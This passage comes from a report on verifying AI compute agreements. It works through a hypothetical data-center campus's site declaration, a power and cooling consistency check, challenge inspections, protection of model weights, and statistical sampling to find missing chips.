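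| L-11 | Gatehouse | 100 | None | None | Security firm | In use | None | No |

A hall's cooling figure is the heat its pipes can carry away. It is higher than the IT power because the electrical equipment in the hall also gives off heat. The cooling plant's figure is the total heat the plant can remove, which is enough for all five halls.

Two attachments cover places outside the boundary. One lists Eastmoor, the operator's other campus, and gives the capacity of the fibre link. The other covers the former data hall beside the fence and its disconnected power cable.

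### Fields kept, added and dropped

The map reference, use and floor area come from the IAEA's form. The state would choose the use from a fixed list, so it could not call a data hall a "technical building". Floor area helps identify a building but is a poor guide to its computing capacity. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100 chips fits in roughly 2,000 square metres, so the rack store at Larkfield would be large enough to hold one.

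The form therefore adds IT power and cooling capacity, though the entry for a gatehouse needs neither. Both figures are maximums, because average consumption changes from day to day and might reveal when a company was training a model. Asking for both makes a false declaration harder, since a state that understated the power of a hall would also have to understate the capacity of the pipes and chillers that cool it.

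The occupant field lists whoever controls the computers. For Hall 4 this is Tenant A, although Larkfield's operator owns the building. The field would not list customers who rent chips by the hour, since they could number in the thousands and change daily.

Construction status is also new. The IAEA learns about future buildings from a state's ten-year plans, which it declares separately. Data halls are built too quickly for that, so their status belongs on the same line as their planned power.

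The IAEA only recommends that states describe a building's previous uses. Computing leaves no traces like those of nuclear work, but a former data hall may still have its cables and pipes, so the Larkfield form requires the description. Inspectors can see from the rack store's entry that the building once had 4 MW of computers, and they can ask what happened to the power supply.

The managed-access flag stays optional, as in the nuclear system.

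The code that links a building to nuclear material accounts has no use here, so a permanent identifier for each hall, like the one in the EU's database, would replace it. The form also omits the number of chips, because operators replace and move them constantly and a company may consider the exact number a trade secret. A separate chip register, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, could record these changes and refer to halls by their identifiers.

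### Notice between yearly updates

The IAEA's yearly schedule would be too slow for a data-center campus. Even with quarterly updates, a company building as fast as the first cluster at Colossus 2 was built could start work the day after one report and be running its chips by the time the next was due.

It would be better to tie notice to events. The deadlines below are illustrations.

| Event | Notice to the inspectorate | What the notice makes possible |
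|---|---|---|
| Work starts on a data hall, or on converting another building into one | 30 days before | Inspectors can see rooms and pipes before walls cover them |
| The first accelerators enter a hall | 14 days before | Inspectors can confirm that the hall is still empty |
| Supply or cooling capacity rises by 10 MW or more, including with mobile equipment | 14 days before, or 2 days after in an emergency | Analysts can repeat the power check |
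| The operator connects a dedicated data link to another campus | 14 days before | Inspectors can treat the two campuses as possible partners in one job |
| Another company takes control of a hall | 14 days after | Inspectors know whom to ask |
| Accelerators equal to 1,000 or more H100s arrive or leave | 14 days before | Inspectors can observe the move and update the register |

One notice could cover a planned series of deliveries. For example, the operator might announce that 50,000 accelerators would arrive over ten weeks to fill Hall 5, and then give no further notice unless the plan changed.

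These deadlines would help even if a dishonest government ignored them, because an analyst who saw new chillers beside Hall 5 without a notice would have found an inconsistency straight away. Under a yearly schedule, the same chillers could be ordinary construction that the state did not have to report yet.

### The unexplained 75 megawatts

An analyst who receives the declaration can compare the power that Larkfield needs with the power it can get:

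Four working halls: 4 × 100 MW × 1.25 = 500 MW

Hall 5, when complete: 100 MW × 1.25 = 125 MW

Declared supply: 500 MW from the grid + 200 MW from the turbines = 700 MW

Unexplained supply: 700 − 500 − 125 = 75 MW

Dividing by the overhead factor of 1.25 gives 60 MW of IT power, enough to run 30,000 accelerators at an assumed 2 kW each. Using Epoch AI's estimate of compute per megawatt at Abilene, 60 MW corresponds to about 74,000 H100 equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides facilities, nobody can rule out ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

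The rack store and gatehouse use too little power to matter, and the annex takes its electricity from the town. The overhead factor matters a great deal. Epoch AI's two standard values, 1.2 and 1.4, give very different results:

| Overhead factor | Power needed by five halls | Unexplained supply | Accelerators it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 600 MW | 100 MW | About 42,000 |
| 1.25 | 625 MW | 75 MW | 30,000 |
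| 1.4 | 700 MW | 0 | 0 |

An operator trying to hide 30,000 accelerators could therefore claim that its cooling was inefficient. Inspectors could test the claim by comparing the meters on the incoming supply with those on the halls. If the four working halls used 400 MW while the campus drew 500 MW, the factor would be 1.25.

The gap could have many innocent explanations. Operators keep spare generators so they can repair one without stopping the computers. They may also buy a larger transformer than they need because they expect to expand, or because the manufacturer sells only certain sizes. The cooling figures support an innocent explanation, since the plant can remove 550 MW of heat and five halls at 110 MW each need exactly that. Hidden computers drawing 60 MW would need about 66 MW of extra cooling.

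The cooling figures do not rule out hidden computers, however, which might have their own chillers or use the capacity reserved for Hall 5. While Hall 5 is empty, the campus needs only 500 of its 700 MW. The remaining 200 MW is much more than 75 MW and could run 80,000 accelerators elsewhere on the campus. The check gives the inspectorate good reason to ask a question, but it is not evidence of a violation.

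### From the question to a visit

The inspectorate asks the state what the extra supply is for and requests three months of hourly readings from the substation and turbine meters. Suppose the agreement allows 14 days for an answer. The state replies that the power company has eight turbines of 25 MW and keeps three in reserve, which accounts for the 75 MW. According to the readings, the campus never drew more than 498 MW.

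The answer is plausible, but the inspectorate has no independent confirmation of the readings, so it decides to visit Hall 5, the cooling plant and the annex. It will start with Hall 5, the only large building on the campus with no declared load. Halls 1 to 4 are a lower priority because they hold the most secrets and inspectors already expect to find tens of thousands of accelerators there, so visiting them would do little to explain the surplus.

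If the agreement followed the Additional Protocol, inspectors could enter any building on the campus with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice if they were already there. A day is probably too short for the operator to remove the hardware. Thirty thousand accelerators in racks of 72 would fill about 417 racks, so the operator would have to drain, disconnect and remove more than 17 racks an hour. The draft by Scher and colleagues also sets a 24-hour limit for challenge inspections. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Each state would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

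Inspectors also need to know who is showing them around. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which concerns inspections of chips sold abroad under US export rules, recommends that the company send its representatives' names and credentials in advance and that inspectors check them on arrival. The paper cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Checking credentials would help against a company that tried this, but much less against a government that could issue its own credentials.

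**Hall 5.** An empty hall is the easiest of the three buildings to check. Thirty thousand accelerators would take up more than half the capacity of a hall this size, so inspectors could not overlook them. Inspectors would look for racks, energised cables and cooling pipes in use. Because the hall is still a shell, they could also compare its rooms with the construction drawings, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Before leaving, they could seal the main circuit breakers and pipe valves. If the seals were intact at the next visit, nobody would have used those connections in between.

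**The cooling plant.** Inspectors can count the chillers, read the capacity on their labels and follow the pipes. A large pipe leading to no declared building would be a significant finding. They can also measure how much heat the plant is removing. Water absorbs about 4.2 megajoules per cubic metre for each degree that it warms, so:

Heat removed (MW) = 4.2 × water flow (m³ per second) × temperature rise (°C)

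If the cooling water warms by 10 degrees, the four halls at full load would need about 10.5 cubic metres of it a second. A hidden 60 MW cluster on the same cooling plant would need another 1.6. If the operator had shut the cluster down during the notice period, the measurement would not reveal it, so it would be worth leaving a sealed flow meter in place.

The declaration gives the annex's server room 0.2 MW, enough for about 100 accelerators. Inspectors can count them, compare their serial numbers with the register and examine the cable from the town grid. A cable that could carry only 0.5 MW would rule out a large cluster, unless there was a second cable. Inspectors could not learn from the hardware in the annex what work the engineers there had run on the computers in Halls 1 to 3.

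If all three visits match the declaration, the inspectorate can accept the explanation about spare turbines with more confidence. It would know that Hall 5 was empty on the day inspectors visited and, from the seals, that the hall stayed disconnected. It would still not know what the chips in the working halls had been doing. Once an operator has deleted the files, a data hall holds no lasting trace like the particles that inspectors collect at nuclear sites.

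### Protecting model weights and customer data

A company's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers set during an AI model's training. Someone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. Customer data on the same machines may be confidential by law.

Inspectors can check a building by counting racks, reading labels and measuring power, without logging in to a computer or connecting anything to the network. For a visit to a working hall, the operator could switch off screens, and inspectors could leave their phones outside and use cameras and scanners that both sides had examined. The host could review each photograph before it left the site. At monitored training facilities, Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to remove storage devices or data.

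The declaration to the inspectorate would list customers by code, such as "Tenant A", but the state would know their names. If inspectors had a specific question about Hall 4, the state could reveal the customer's name to a few officials.

The layout of the racks and cables is harder to hide, and it shows how the operator connects its chips, which competitors would like to know. An operator could hang sheets over the network equipment, but not over the accelerators that inspectors have come to count. Military data centers are harder still, so Scher and colleagues would rely more on automated monitoring there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They acknowledge that states might consider this different treatment unfair.

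### Could the map help an attacker?

A list of campuses with maps and power figures would be useful to a saboteur, but Epoch AI already publishes the locations and estimated power of many large campuses, and a foreign military can take its own pictures. States have also exchanged more dangerous information. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic nuclear weapons under a classified agreement included in the 1991 START I treaty.

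The reply is more convincing about rival governments than about criminals and terrorists, who have no military satellites and would gain more from a leak. Larkfield's declaration shows that one cooling plant serves all five halls, so damage to that plant could stop the whole campus. The inspectorate could reduce the risk by encrypting declarations and leaving detailed drawings of cables and pipes on the site, where inspectors could read them during a visit. The basic list could still leak, and a company cannot move a campus afterwards.

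Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips gathered in declared places are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. They expect this threat to deter violations. A government deciding whether to sign would see that signing would make its own campuses easier to disable too. It might accept this if it feared its rivals' secret AI projects more than an attack.

### What the chips compute

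A hall can contain exactly the declared equipment while its operator trains a forbidden model, so a site declaration could support other checks on computing but not replace them.

One of these checks would use the hall's data connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an outside verifier record a timestamped hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data center. A hash is a short code computed from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. The verifier could later ask the operator to show that its declared jobs match the recorded hashes. A match could satisfy the verifier that the operator had not run undeclared work on the cluster.

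This would work only if the verifier had covered every connection. A fibre missing from the plans would defeat it, so inspectors who know the buildings could help by finding where cables enter each hall. Somebody would have to decide separately whether the declared jobs were allowed.

Few of these technical checks are ready. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around monitoring devices on or near chips until research advances substantially. They consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence easier to start soon, but are unsure how reliable these would be. The occupant field would show inspectors whose staff to interview.

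### Remote users and moved chips

Customers can use the computers in a declared hall from another continent. If Tenant A rented half of Hall 4 to a foreign company, the declaration would look the same. A state could require tenants to identify their largest customers and keep records for inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten found such a duty to check customers in only two of the eight proposals. A customer could still hide behind a shell company, but monitoring inside the hall would still cover its work.

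Moved chips are a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips more than on data centers, partly because a state could hide a data center and partly because advances in distributed training may let many small sites work as one. They think even relatively small data centers may need monitoring, since several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together.

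Inspectors can detect missing chips without counting all of them. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Halls 1 to 3 hold about 150,000 accelerators at 2 kW each. If the operator had removed 5 percent of them, or 7,500, inspectors checking a sample of 59 would find a gap about 95 percent of the time. If it had removed 1 percent, they would need to check 299 for the same chance of finding one. These numbers hold only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a dummy with a copied label. Inspectors would also have to visit Eastmoor at the same time, or the operator could fill the gaps with chips from there.

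Checking a sample of chips can reveal that some are missing, but not where they went. Thirty thousand accelerators in one place would need about 75 MW, which would be difficult to disguise. Spread over 30 buildings, they would need only 2.5 MW in each. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program searching satellite images found every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. They also estimate that, of 20.2 million AI chips produced, about a million have no known owner. No site declaration would include these chips, so finding them would depend on sales records, intelligence and people willing to report them.
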